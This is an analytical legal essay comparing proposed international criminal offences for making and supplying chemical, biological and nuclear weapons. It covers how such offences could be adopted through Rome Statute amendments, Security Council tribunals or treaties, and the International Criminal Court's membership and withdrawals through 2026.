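The Harvard Sussex draft makes development a crime but does not mention research. The drafters give "development" the meaning it has in the two weapons conventions. Their commentary quotes Nicholas Sims, a specialist on the Biological Weapons Convention, who acknowledged that the line between development and research is artificial. Negotiators regularly ban development but not research because nobody can verify a ban on research, and Sims wrote that this requires "a suspension of disbelief". For chemical weapons, the drafters rely on Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, who define development as preparing for production. They suggest that the equipment and methods used will help a court distinguish development from permitted research.

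In clear cases, equipment is good evidence of whether someone is developing a weapon. A chemist who designs a production line to make nerve agent by the tonne is preparing for production, unlike one who makes a few milligrams to test a gas mask. But a chemist who screens a hundred new compounds to find the most lethal may use the same glassware as a pesticide company, in which case only his purpose distinguishes his work from the company's.

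The draft's definition of a chemical weapon helps the prosecutor more here than the word "develops". A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection. So a chemist who makes even a gram for a weapons programme has arguably produced a chemical weapon, whatever stage the programme has reached. A chemist who works only on paper or a computer has produced no chemical, so the case depends on whether the calculations were research or development.

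Kellman avoids the problem because his offence concerns goods. Under his proposal, secretly handling a controlled precursor is a crime at any stage, while calculations alone are not criminal. Kellman suggests that proliferation could include the diversion of specialised expertise, but does not explain how scientists would declare what they know.

McDade forbids the illegal manufacture or possession of nuclear weapons, fissile material and "nuclear weapon technology", which includes detailed, unpublished designs. A person could therefore be guilty for keeping a drawing, even before developing a weapon. The designs must, however, show machinery for making weapons or fissile material, or machinery for making that machinery. Centrifuge drawings count, but a blueprint of the warhead itself seems not to, because a warhead is not such machinery. This is surely an oversight, but a court reading the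 clause strictly might acquit the warhead's designer of possessing the blueprint.

### Goods with innocent uses

The Harvard Sussex draft defines weapons by purpose, as the two conventions do. This protects legitimate industry and covers agents not yet invented. At the Cambridge workshop, one participant opposed any list of banned items because some governments had already argued that chemicals missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists were allowed. Another asked about people who build a plant knowing that it could make either weapons or civilian products, but not which it will make. The published text covers a plant only if someone intends it for weapons, so a builder who knows only that it could make them probably commits no offence.

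Kellman thought this was the draft's main weakness. Weapons programmes use equipment and materials that also have legitimate uses, and before an attack it is extremely hard to prove what somebody meant to do with them. He wanted it to be illegal to receive, supply or smuggle weapons precursors, critical materials or critical equipment unless the activity was declared and regulated. Honest companies could protect themselves by registering. Prosecutors would need customs records and licence files instead of evidence of secret plans, and the police could act long before anyone had a weapon.

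His objection is strong for fermenters but weak for artillery shells full of sarin, which have no civilian use. Courts can also infer purpose from circumstances, as the Dutch judges did with van Anraat, but Iraq was already using gas at the time. A prosecutor who intercepts the first shipment to a new programme has much less evidence of purpose.

Kellman did not draft his alternative as a clause, and he argued that secrecy must raise a presumption of criminal purpose without saying whether the accused could rebut it. A rebuttable presumption would require the accused to prove his innocence, which Article 67 of the Rome Statute forbids. If the presumption were irrebuttable, an importer who forgot a form would be guilty of the same international crime as someone arming a terrorist group. Legislators could avoid the presumption by making secret handling an offence in itself, with higher penalties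 if the prosecutor also proves a hostile purpose.

The offence also works only where there is a duty to declare. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to report to, so a microbiologist in a country with weak licensing laws might have no such duty. To cover false declarations, such as the trader's pesticide paperwork, Kellman would have to treat them as equivalent to no declaration.

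McDade's definitions have the opposite problem, because they cover too much ordinary industry. He defines fissile material to include uranium enriched to any level above the natural one, which covers the fuel in most nuclear power stations. One of his forms of "fraud" is using technology obtained or developed under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects peaceful nuclear work, to make weapons or fissile material. Read literally, these definitions would make criminals of the engineers who enrich reactor fuel in Japan or Brazil. McDade was thinking of North Korea and Iran. Adding "for use in a weapon" would solve the problem, but would again require the prosecutor to prove purpose.

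### What the accused must have known

At the Cambridge workshop, one participant explained that a person acts "knowingly" if he knows what he is doing, even if he does not know that it is illegal. Another preferred "unlawfully and intentionally". A third had heard that many technicians in weapons programmes did not know about the two conventions, and did not want that to excuse them. Others wanted some protection for people who made an honest and reasonable mistake.

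The published draft is a compromise. Article II gives the accused a defence if they "reasonably believed" the treaty did not prohibit the conduct. The drafters meant this to protect unwitting subordinates, such as a technician who thinks he is growing bacteria for a vaccine. One participant had objected that such a defence would undermine the rule that superior orders are no excuse. In response, the commentary states that an official cannot establish a reasonable belief merely by pointing to orders.

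The defence is unusually generous because it appears to excuse mistakes of law as well as mistakes of fact. The definition permits chemicals for law enforcement, so a minister might produce a memorandum from her government's lawyers stating that hers was for police use. That argument would fail for sarin in artillery shells, but a court might accept it for a drug that puts people to sleep. If governments negotiate the text again, they could bar the accused from relying on legal advice she commissioned to protect herself.

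"Knowingly" is harder to apply to someone who avoids finding out. A participant at Cambridge thought a company should not be liable for merely suspecting what its customer was doing. The draft has no rule on a supplier who has strong suspicions but asks no questions, so a conviction might depend on how the national court interpreted "knowingly".

McDade's text is confused on this point. All his offences require an "intent to develop or acquire" nuclear weapons, their technology or fissile material. This fits people who build bombs for a state, but not dealers, who intend to sell. It also conflicts with his most original offence, the failure to secure lawfully held weapons or material. He wants to punish people whose poor security allows a theft, or who leave out safety devices that would prevent an accidental or unauthorised explosion. He amends Article 30 of the Rome Statute so that negligence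 is enough, but keeps the requirement of intent to develop or acquire. A careless officer has no such intent, so he would have a defence.

The aim is sensible, since a stolen warhead is dangerous whether or not the guard was dishonest. But a prison sentence for negligence would depend on a judge's view of what counts as reasonable security, and McDade doesn't refer to a standard for measuring it. The drafters could tie the offence to a breach of published security rules.

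### Scale, shared plans and old programmes

The Harvard Sussex draft sets no minimum quantity. The drafters warn in their commentary that a threshold would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who deliberately stayed below it. They leave trivial cases to the prosecutors of the state concerned. This works reasonably well in a treaty that relies on national courts, which routinely try both small and large crimes. If governments moved the offence into the Rome Statute, the Court's gravity test would screen out trivial cases.

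Kellman's offence would use the thresholds that regulators have chosen. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, plants must declare phosphorus trichloride, a precursor of sarin, only if they make more than 30 tonnes of it a year. A producer who stopped at 29 tonnes would not have to declare it, which is the loophole the Harvard Sussex drafters wanted to avoid.

They also decided against an offence of conspiracy, meaning an agreement to commit a crime, because legal systems disagree about whether an agreement alone should be punishable. None of the seven treaties they used as models, on subjects such as hijacking and torture, names conspiracy as a separate offence. An American official at Cambridge wanted to include it. The omission leaves only a small gap, because the draft already covers orders, encouragement and attempts, but two officials who agree on a programme and are arrested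 before acting on it might escape liability. McDade includes conspiracy so that a court can hold the whole chain of command responsible, though he acknowledges that many civil law countries do not have the offence.

Some Cambridge participants worried that many people would become international criminals on the day the treaty took effect. Others replied that the treaty would not apply to past acts but could apply to continuing ones. A general who still kept old gas shells after the treaty took effect would commit an offence by "retaining" them, but a chemist who had made them and retired before then would not. Article II protects people who are destroying a stock as the conventions require.

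McDade is concerned about a government that obtains nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, as he says North Korea did, and later uses it to build bombs. His clauses date the fraud from when the state first obtained the technology, even if that was before the offence existed. If the government turns to weapons after the new law takes effect, a prosecutor can charge that act and hardly needs this rule. If it did so earlier, the rule would punish people for acts committed before the statute existed, so McDade has to amend the article of the Rome Statute that forbids this. In some places he also links the rule to the wrong definition, citing deceit when he means the misuse of peaceful technology.

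### Who is exempt

The Harvard Sussex draft exempts no class of people. Article II rules out the defence that the accused acted in an official capacity, under orders or in accordance with national law. This is its sharpest difference from the treaties on nuclear terrorism and transport, which exclude the official activities of armed forces. The drafters also left out the usual exception for crimes confined to one country, so that the offence would cover a tyrant who gasses his own people. But they accepted in the commentary that heads of state and some senior officials keep their immunity from foreign courts while in office.

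The participants at Cambridge disagreed about how far down the hierarchy the treaty should reach. One wanted to include the people who run the fermenters. Another feared that this would discourage technicians from defecting and suggested an amnesty for those who testify. The published text has no such amnesty. It allows states to prosecute companies if their own law permits this, whereas McDade's tribunal could try only individuals.

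Kellman's proposed offence is aimed at private groups and their suppliers. He doubted that a state would criminalise its own programme, and he found it hard to see how someone working for a state outside the relevant treaty could be liable.

McDade would exempt anyone acting lawfully for a nuclear-weapon state, meaning the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises and any country outside the treaty whose weapons the head of the IAEA has confirmed before a cut-off date. Israel, India and Pakistan would therefore have to declare their arsenals and admit inspectors to protect their scientists from prosecution. McDade hoped this would encourage openness, but the exemption would also give a government close to having a bomb a reason to finish it before the cut-off date. North Korea might claim the same protection.

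The exemption also weakens his negligence offence, which covers only weapons and material that nuclear-weapon states hold lawfully. Most of the people who guard these are exempt officials, so a prosecutor would have to argue that a negligent guard is not lawfully performing his duties. McDade's attempt suggests that adding nuclear weapons to the Harvard Sussex draft is the hardest part of the drafting, although Kellman had thought it would be straightforward.

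### The three suspects under each text

Suppose the army never fires the nerve-gas shells. To apply McDade's clauses, suppose also that the same three people worked on a uranium bomb in a country that does not qualify for his exemption.

| Suspect | Harvard Sussex draft | Kellman | McDade, for a nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Guilty of ordering production | Probably not covered | Guilty, including of hiding the plant from inspectors |
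| Chief scientist | Guilty of developing and producing | Probably not covered | Guilty of manufacture; orders may reduce the sentence |
| Trader | Guilty if he knew the purpose | Guilty if he evaded controls on the goods | Doubtful, because he intended only to sell |

The Harvard Sussex draft is the most effective against the minister and the chemist. Neither can claim to have reasonably believed that filling shells with nerve agent was lawful, and her concealment of the programme from the OPCW is evidence that she knew it was not. The draft's commentary describes a similar case in which state A develops weapons and threatens its neighbour. The neighbour could ask any party to the treaty to hand over the people responsible, including a seller in a third country who had knowingly given substantial help.

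The draft covers the trader's precursors and reactors as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but the prosecutor would still have to prove when the trader learned the truth. Under Kellman's offence, the prosecutor could rely on the false paperwork if the reactors and precursors were on a control list. Kellman's approach therefore works better against traders, although it does little about the government that places the order.

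McDade makes it a crime to lie to IAEA inspectors on duty or hide information from them. This charge would be useful against the minister because her lies would be on record, while a prosecutor might struggle to prove that she had decided to build a bomb. The Harvard Sussex draft has no equivalent offence for chemical inspections. For the nuclear trader, a prosecutor would have to rely on McDade's separate rule on aiding and abetting.

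### What became of the Harvard Sussex draft

Governments took the most interest in the draft in 2002. On 31 January the Netherlands presented it to the European Union's working group on public international law. The delegations agreed to submit it to their governments, along with several delegations' favourable comments. On 29 April the British government included a treaty of this kind among eleven possible measures in a consultation paper on biological weapons. That November the Foreign Office told a parliamentary committee that the government would be ready to see the idea taken forward, but it did not offer to do so itself.

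Meselson and Robinson hoped that a group of states would submit the draft to the UN General Assembly, whose legal committee might agree on a text within a year. No state is known to have done so. In about 2008, the program could name only the Netherlands and Britain as states that had publicly taken note of the draft. It republished the text in 2011 in a special issue of its journal, with a chronology and a bibliography. The Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* confirms that no such law exists but suggests that the draft may yet encourage one.

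Participants at the Cambridge workshop foresaw many of the obstacles. According to the workshop notes, one said the treaty needed a sponsor, either a government or a campaigning organisation. Another reported that governments were tired of new treaties, and that developing countries resented rules written by Western states without them. The United States could not take a position. The legal committee was busy with the nuclear terrorism treaty, and some participants feared that the draft would distract from talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Those talks collapsed in 2001. The nuclear terrorism treaty was not finished until 2005, which suggests that Meselson and Robinson's estimate of one year was very optimistic.

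Nuclear weapons were a more basic problem. One participant pointed out that a nuclear-armed state could try a foreigner for making nerve gas, while the foreigner's state could not try anyone for making a warhead. Another thought it arbitrary to treat death by gas differently from death by radiation. The drafters answered that treaties already banned chemical and biological weapons for almost everyone, and that they were only extending those bans to individuals. That is a good legal answer, but it does not remove the resentment of this unequal treatment, which also shaped the bargain over the Rome Statute two months after the workshop.

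Security Council resolution 1540 probably further reduced demand for the Harvard Sussex draft, because it dealt with the private dealers and terrorists whom governments then feared most. The draft's main remaining benefit was a way to prosecute officials, and few governments wanted to expose their own ministers and scientists to arrest abroad.

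## Getting a new offence adopted

Even a well-drafted offence has no effect until enough governments accept it, and the number needed depends on the route. A sponsor could propose amending the Rome Statute, ask the Security Council for a special tribunal, pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly, or negotiate one with whichever governments are willing. Amending the Statute has the fullest record, because states have been trying to add weapons crimes to it since 2009.

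### What Articles 121 and 123 require

Any State Party may propose an amendment. The UN Secretary-General circulates the text, and after at least three months the Assembly of States Parties, the yearly meeting of the Court's members, decides by majority vote whether to take it up. Under Article 123, a majority of all States Parties can also call a review conference like the one in Kampala. In both cases, if the States Parties cannot reach consensus, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of all of them, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

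The Court had 125 members on 7 December 2026, according to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). Two-thirds of 125 is 83.3, so 84 states must vote in favour, and 42 can block a proposal by opposing it, abstaining or not attending. Membership can change, and the Assembly of States Parties (2025) regretted that one state had given notice of withdrawal that June. With 124 members, the threshold would be 83.

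After an ordinary amendment is adopted, it enters into force only once seven-eighths of the members (110 of 125) have ratified it, so 16 members can block it by not ratifying. Once in force, it also binds the members that have not ratified it, though they may leave the Court immediately.

Changes to Articles 5 to 8, which list and define the crimes, follow a different rule in Article 121(5). A change takes effect for each member one year after that member accepts it, with no minimum number of ratifications. However, the Court may not try the new crime if it is committed by nationals of a member that has not accepted the change, or on that member's territory.

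The rule strongly protects a reluctant member. Suppose the trader's country accepts a new offence of supplying prohibited weapons, but the country with the nerve-gas plant, also a member, does not. The Court could not try the minister or the chemist, who are nationals of the second country, or the trader for anything he did there. McDade concedes that the members least likely to accept such an amendment are those that want to keep the option of building the weapon.

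McDade's amendments fall under both rules. Adding "crimes of nuclear weapon proliferation" to Article 5 would bind only the states that accept it. But he would also amend Article 13 to let the head of the IAEA refer cases, Article 24 to let one offence apply retroactively, and Article 30 so that negligence could be enough for liability. On a plain reading of Article 121, each of those three changes needs 110 ratifications. The states that drafted the aggression amendments also had to decide which rule applied. Their 2009 draft, which the Assembly of States Parties circulated, left the choice undecided, with the two rules in brackets. At Kampala they applied the rule for crimes to the whole package, including new articles on jurisdiction.

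A sponsor could cite that precedent, but leaving the general articles unchanged would be safer. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided", so the definition of the offence can set a lower standard.

### Nationals of states outside the Court

Article 121(5) mentions only States Parties. In the preamble to the 2017 weapons amendments, however, the members repeated their understanding from Kampala that states outside the Statute have the same protection as States Parties that have not accepted an amendment.

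Heller argued in *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* (Opinio Juris) that this statement has no legal effect. Judges must first apply the Statute, the Elements of Crimes and the Court's rules of procedure, and none of these contains the limit. When the members wanted to exclude non-members from the crime of aggression, they wrote the exclusion into an article. Heller also finds it odd that a Russian soldier who used poison gas in Georgia could face trial in The Hague, but one who used ricin there could not, even if Georgia had ratified the amendment.

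A defence lawyer would reply that a treaty's preamble forms part of its context, and that doubt favours the accused. Heller admits some sympathy for the first point, because he thinks interpreters should follow the drafters' intention. He used that method to argue that the 1998 text leaves out chemical weapons, so to be consistent he should probably respect the preamble too.

The dispute over the preamble matters less for people who make weapons than for people who use them. A soldier who attacks a neighbouring country commits his crime on that country's territory, while a chemist usually works in his own country. If that country is outside the Court, none of his conduct takes place on a member's territory, so the dispute does not affect him. It could matter for a foreign trader who buys or ships precursors in a member state that has accepted the new offence.

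### Belgium and "military preparations"

Belgium circulated its first ideas in February 2009, including a draft of the missing annex of banned weapons. Other states commented, and by October Belgium had replaced the annex with direct additions to Article 8 so that no member would be bound without its consent.

Nineteen states sponsored the first of the three resulting amendments, which extended the existing weapons crimes to internal wars, and the Kampala conference adopted it. The second, which had fourteen sponsors, covered the use of biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. For chemical weapons, it also covered "engaging in any military preparations" to use them, a phrase from Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This addition brought the proposal closer to the missing offence than any other weapons amendment before the Assembly.

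Still, the clause would have been narrow. It belonged to Article 8, so the prosecutor would have had to prove that there was an armed conflict and that the conduct was linked to it. Officers who moved gas shells up to the guns and trained the crews would probably have been liable, but a chemist in a peacetime laboratory would not.

According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Informal compilation of proposals to amend the Rome Statute* (2015), Belgium suggested deleting the words after comments from other states, because Article 8 deals only with the use of weapons and the same formula should apply to all of them. The printed draft still contains the words. Belgium's argument is about consistent drafting and does not deny that preparations are dangerous, but delegations could raise it against any attempt to put production or supply into Article 8. A sponsor would do better to propose a separate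 article, as states did for aggression, where "preparation" is part of the definition.

The first text punished the use of weapons "as defined by and in violation of" the weapons conventions. Belgium also proposed to drop "in violation of", because a state might ratify the amendment without having joined the relevant convention, and its soldiers would then not violate that convention by using the weapons. If an offence of making chemical weapons contained those words, a chemist from a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention would have the same defence.

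The sponsors said in 2009 that they would not send amendments to Kampala without "overwhelming support". States accepted the ban on using biological weapons in 2017, eight years after Belgium proposed it, but in the same vote they did not add landmines or explicitly name chemical weapons. Belgium was still presenting an amendment to Article 8 in 2024.

### Mexico and nuclear weapons

Mexico proposed in 2009 making it a war crime to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It deliberately avoided the annex because some states held that only a treaty could create the comprehensive ban that the annex requires. The later version in the 2015 compilation drops threats and adds "Employing nuclear weapons" to the list of war crimes for wars between states.

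Mexico argued that a Statute that criminalises the use of expanding bullets cannot sensibly omit nuclear weapons, whose indiscriminate effects are much greater. To reassure opponents, it said that the amendment would bind only members that accepted it, would leave room for a plea of self-defence in the extreme case that the International Court of Justice had left open in 1996, and did not address whether states may possess the weapons. Mexico thus gave up any claim against the people who build nuclear weapons in order to win support for punishing their use.

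This did not help much. In *Criminalise WMD* (2009), Glasius, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, reported that no other state had joined Mexico's proposal and that Mexico had received confidential advice not to push it. Powerful states were also privately resisting Belgium's much milder amendments. In 2024 Mexico was still introducing its text to the Assembly's working group on amendments. Britain and France, the Court's two nuclear-armed members, could have declined to accept it, so their legal position was never at risk. Nuclear-armed states presumably dislike the stigma, which an offence of making the weapons would also carry.

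Glasius also blames the campaigners. At Rome in 1998, she writes, the small community working against chemical and biological weapons seemed largely unaware of the negotiations, so hardly anyone defended the clauses on those weapons when Arab states objected. Women's rights groups, which attended in large numbers, made remarkable progress. Her explanation fits the later history of the Harvard Sussex draft, which never had a campaign behind it.

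### How many states ratify

When members do adopt an amendment, most are slow to ratify it. The December 2024 report of the Assembly of States Parties' working group gives these figures as of 12 November 2024.

| Amendment | Adopted | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Poison, gas and expanding bullets in internal wars | 2010 | 46 |
| Crime of aggression | 2010 | 46 |
| Deletion of Article 124 | 2015 | 23 |
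| Biological weapons | 2017 | 22 |
| Fragments invisible to X-rays | 2017 | 20 |
| Blinding lasers | 2017 | 20 |
| Starvation of civilians in internal wars | 2019 | 18 |

The biological weapons amendment gained about three ratifications a year, although nearly every government has promised never to have such weapons. At that rate, half the Court's members would have accepted it by the late 2030s. The slow pace is more likely due to indifference than opposition, since few governments can object to the amendment itself and parliaments have little reason to hurry over a crime that nobody expects their own soldiers to commit. The same indifference would slow the adoption of an offence of making the weapons.

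Article 124 lets a new member refuse the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for its first seven years. Deleting it is an ordinary amendment, which seven-eighths of the members must ratify. After nine years, it had 23 of the roughly 110 ratifications needed. McDade's proposed changes to the general articles would need the same share and would face far more opposition.

### Ecocide

Vanuatu, supported by Fiji and Samoa, proposed ecocide as a fifth core crime in September 2024. The proposal defines it as "unlawful or wanton acts" by a person who knows the acts are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is also either widespread or long-term. An act is unlawful if it breaks national or international law, and wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

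The proposal is the closest model for a weapons-making offence. It requires neither a war nor a position of leadership, and under the draft elements the acts need only have been likely to cause the damage. It also sets a lower mental element than Article 30, which normally requires that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Under the proposal, knowing of a substantial likelihood is enough. An official who builds a stock of nerve agent knows that she is creating a comparable danger to people.

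Sierra Leone's 2023 proposal would also punish conduct that comes before the final harm. It would make the slave trade a separate crime from enslavement and would cover "every act of trade or transport" of an enslaved person. A weapons offence would similarly treat suppliers separately from users. But Sierra Leone's text keeps the usual requirement of an attack on civilians or an armed conflict, which an offence covering peacetime weapons programmes could not include.

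Ecocide has some supporters, but far fewer than the 84 it needs. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the Court, lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October 2024, Nigeria in May 2025, and the Republic of Congo and Burundi in July 2025. Burundi left the Court in 2017 and has no vote. Governments first voted on ecocide at a conservation congress in October 2025, but the vote was not binding. The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* reports that 46 states voted and that more were in favour than abstained, with Norway and several Gulf oil producers among the few against. The article says it is too soon to expect the required majority. Even 46 yes votes from Court members would be little more than half the number needed.

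The definition of ecocide is also disputed. Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Ecocide Question*, debate whether it is too broad and too vague, and Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, discusses a rival proposal to add "environmental destruction" to the list of crimes against humanity. A chemical or biological weapons offence could start from the firmer definitions in the weapons conventions.

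The ecocide campaign has advanced faster in national law. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* records that Belgium's ecocide offence took effect on 1 September 2026 and that Croatia's government sent a proposed ecocide offence to parliament two weeks later. A chemical weapons offence would start well ahead in national law too, because 166 states already report some law against making the weapons.

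### The Assembly in December 2026

New proposals also have to wait until the Assembly has time for them. Its working group on amendments met only twice in 2024, and the crime of aggression has dominated the agenda since. Five states circulated a paper that November on widening the Court's jurisdiction over the crime, and a formal amendment proposal followed in April 2025. According to the Assembly of States Parties, opponents thought the existing rules reflected a balance struck at Kampala, and the question is now deferred until the special session of 2029. The working group has continued to discuss it, and GIPA (2026), an institute concerned with preventing aggression, reports that two of its experts briefed a sub-group in April.

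Relations with the United States were the more urgent matter when the members met on 30 November 2026. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) says that the members moved the session from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions on Court officials and visa restrictions on delegates and campaigners. According to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026), they also cut it from eleven days to eight. On the last day they unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contacts meant to soften or delay further sanctions.

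Van den Berg traces the dispute to the Court's claim to jurisdiction over nationals of states that are not party to the Statute, including American troops. A proliferation offence would be most useful against officials of such states, so a sponsor proposing one now would be asking members to widen a dispute they are trying to calm.

### A tribunal from the Security Council

The Security Council can avoid the Court's amendment rules by creating a tribunal by resolution, as it did for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. McDade adapts the statutes of those tribunals for his proposed nuclear tribunal. Under his proposal, the Council would declare that illegal proliferation threatens peace, and the tribunal would have jurisdiction over the territory of every UN member. It could take over cases from national courts and retry people whose national trials were shams. McDade would probably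 put it in Vienna, near the IAEA, whose inspectors would supply much of the evidence.

Under McDade's draft, the tribunal would try serious violations of customary law, and the Council would declare that proliferation is one. This legal basis is weak, because McDade himself finds that scholars disagree about whether such a customary rule exists, and that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea could claim to have objected to it throughout. When the Council set up the Yugoslavia tribunal, the UN Secretary-General advised that it should apply only rules that were beyond doubt customary, so that nobody would be punished under new law. Limiting McDade's tribunal to conduct after the resolution would largely resolve the concern about new law, because suspects would have fair warning. But the concern would remain for his fraud offence, which reaches back to conduct before the resolution.

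The political weakness is more serious. The Security Council's five permanent members are the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and McDade accepts that this creates a perception of a conflict of interest. His exemption would protect their officials, but not those of countries they shield. Unless those countries also qualified for the exemption, Russia would have to expose North Korean scientists to trial, China Pakistani scientists, and the United States Israeli scientists. The Council has a poor record on much smaller requests. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria to the Court in 2014, and in 2015 Russia vetoed a tribunal for the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine.

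McDade wants states to pursue the tribunal and the amendment together. He argues that members of the Court would have no reason to resist the amendment if the tribunal could try their nationals anyway, and that some might prefer The Hague to a court that looks like an instrument of the West. The argument works only if the tribunal comes first, and any one of five governments can prevent that. The amendment by itself would also do little about Iran and North Korea, the countries he worries about most, because they are outside the Statute. He would let the head of the IAEA refer cases partly to get around this, but his draft of Article 12 still requires those cases to have a link to a member's territory or nationals.

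### A convention without a veto

The General Assembly can adopt a treaty and open it for signature, and no state has a veto there. The 2005 nuclear terrorism convention began there, and this route suits the Harvard Sussex draft, which relies on national courts rather than a new international one. But the Assembly's legal committee prefers consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a text for years. The International Law Commission finished draft articles for a convention on crimes against humanity in 2019. Although no government defends these crimes, the committee argued over the draft until late 2024, when the Assembly called a negotiating conference for 2028 and 2029.

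Governments that do not want to wait can negotiate a treaty among themselves. Canada did this with landmines in October 1996, when it invited other states to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban. Negotiators in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds vote, and they refused to weaken the text to bring in the United States. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. It obliges its parties to impose criminal penalties for making and transferring mines as well as using them, which is roughly what a proliferation treaty would have to do.

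The drawback of a new treaty is that the most important states may not join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. An offence limited to chemical and biological weapons would have less of this problem, because almost every state has already renounced them. Even a treaty with forty parties would make travel risky for a weapons chemist if it let them try foreigners for work done at home, though those parties would probably include few of the countries where he would want to live.

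In November 2023, Syrian victims' groups and lawyers proposed an Exceptional Chemical Weapons Tribunal, which would be founded in a similar way. Willing states would create it by treaty and lend it their own jurisdiction over the crime. Its sponsors wanted it because Syria had not joined the Rome Statute and vetoes had blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court. States had not created the tribunal by the time Assad fell in December 2024. Syria's new rulers could now lend it jurisdiction over crimes on Syrian territory, as Ukraine does for the aggression tribunal, though they might prefer to hold the trials in Damascus.

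The plan covers the use of chemical weapons. Adding their manufacture to the tribunal's statute would be easy to draft but harder to justify in law. Many states accept that any country may try a person who gassed civilians, so they have a recognised power that they can delegate to the tribunal. The power to try a chemist who only made the gas would have to come from his own country, the country where he worked, or a treaty that both had joined. Even then, the tribunal could not try him for Syria's old stocks unless making them was already an offence when he made them.

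## Arresting the accused and reaching states outside the Court

Even if the Court's members adopted an offence of making or supplying prohibited weapons, and a prosecutor had good evidence against the minister, the chemist and the trader, the Court could try them only if it had jurisdiction over them and some government arrested them. Most countries that have such weapons, or that other governments accuse of making them, have not joined the Rome Statute.

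### Who is outside

The table lists the nine states that have nuclear weapons, along with countries that the US State Department's yearly reports on arms control compliance have accused of chemical or biological weapons work or raised concerns about. It also includes Egypt, which analysts have long suspected of having a chemical weapons programme. Most of these governments deny the accusations. The last column uses the Dutch government's list of parties to the statute of the International Criminal Court.

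| State | Nuclear weapons | Alleged chemical or biological work | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | – | Party |
| France | Yes | – | Party |
| United States | Yes | – | Signed only |
| Russia | Yes | Both | Signed only |
| Israel | Yes, undeclared | – | Signed only |
| China | Yes | Biological | Never signed |
| India | Yes | – | Never signed |
| Pakistan | Yes | – | Never signed |
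| North Korea | Yes | Both | Never signed |
| Iran | No | Both | Signed only |
| Syria | No | Chemical, under Assad | Signed only |
| Egypt | No | Chemical | Signed only |
| Myanmar | No | Chemical | Never signed |

The United States, Israel and Russia signed the Rome Statute but have since told the United Nations that they do not intend to ratify it, so they are not parties. Britain and France are therefore the only members on the list, and both gave up chemical and biological weapons decades ago. With its present membership, the Court would rarely have a minister to try for her own government's weapons programme.

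The Court could sometimes reach people from non-member countries. In 2018 its judges held that they had jurisdiction over the deportation of the Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-member, because part of the crime had happened in Bangladesh, a member, where the victims had fled. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a trader who sends precursors from a non-member to a buyer in a member state. The drafters could strengthen this argument by defining supply to include delivery, so that the offence takes place in both countries.

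Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, reports that Libya, another non-member, accepted the Court's jurisdiction by declaration in 2025. Syria's new rulers could do the same, but this would cover only the old regime's attacks, not its production of weapons.

### Seven members on their way out

A state's withdrawal from the Court takes effect a year after the UN Secretary-General receives its notice, unless the notice gives a later date. Seven of the Court's 125 members have begun to leave, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026).

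| State | Notice | Withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 |
| Naoero (formerly Nauru) | Announced September 2026 | One year after formal notice |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 |

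Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali announced in 2025 that they would leave the Court but did not send formal notices until June 2026. Hungary gave notice in June 2025 and took it back on 29 May 2026, days before it would have left, as the United Nations' notice *Hungary* (2026) shows.

The reasons for leaving the Court differ. Chad complained that the Court concentrates on Africa, but it also said that an American official had asked it on 23 July to reconsider its membership, according to Quell (2026), *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Chad gave notice of withdrawal four days later. Venezuela made a similar complaint of bias while the Court was investigating Venezuelan security forces, according to *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw*. In September President Trump urged governments at the United Nations to leave, and only Naoero announced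 that it would, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026).

None of the seven appears in the table of weapons states, so their departure removes no obvious defendant, but it leaves fewer countries with a duty to arrest one. If all seven leave and no other state joins, the Court will have 118 members, and a sponsor of the new offence will need 79 votes instead of 84. That would help the campaign only slightly, because it has far fewer than 79 supporters.

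People can also be charged after their state leaves the Court for what they did while it was a member. The Philippines left in March 2019, but the Court took its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, into custody in March 2025 over killings in his "war on drugs". To avoid charges over a secret arsenal, a minister would have to withdraw her country from the Court before starting to build it.

### Warrants and arrests

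The Court had issued about sixty public arrest warrants by 2025. That November its president, Judge Tomoko Akane, told the UN General Assembly that 33 publicly known warrants remained unexecuted, according to TRT World's *ICC urges member states to enforce arrest warrants for war criminals* (2025). On 11 May 2026 the Court held seven detainees, according to its own figures, quoted in Chad's notice of withdrawal. It had opened 13 investigations since 2002.

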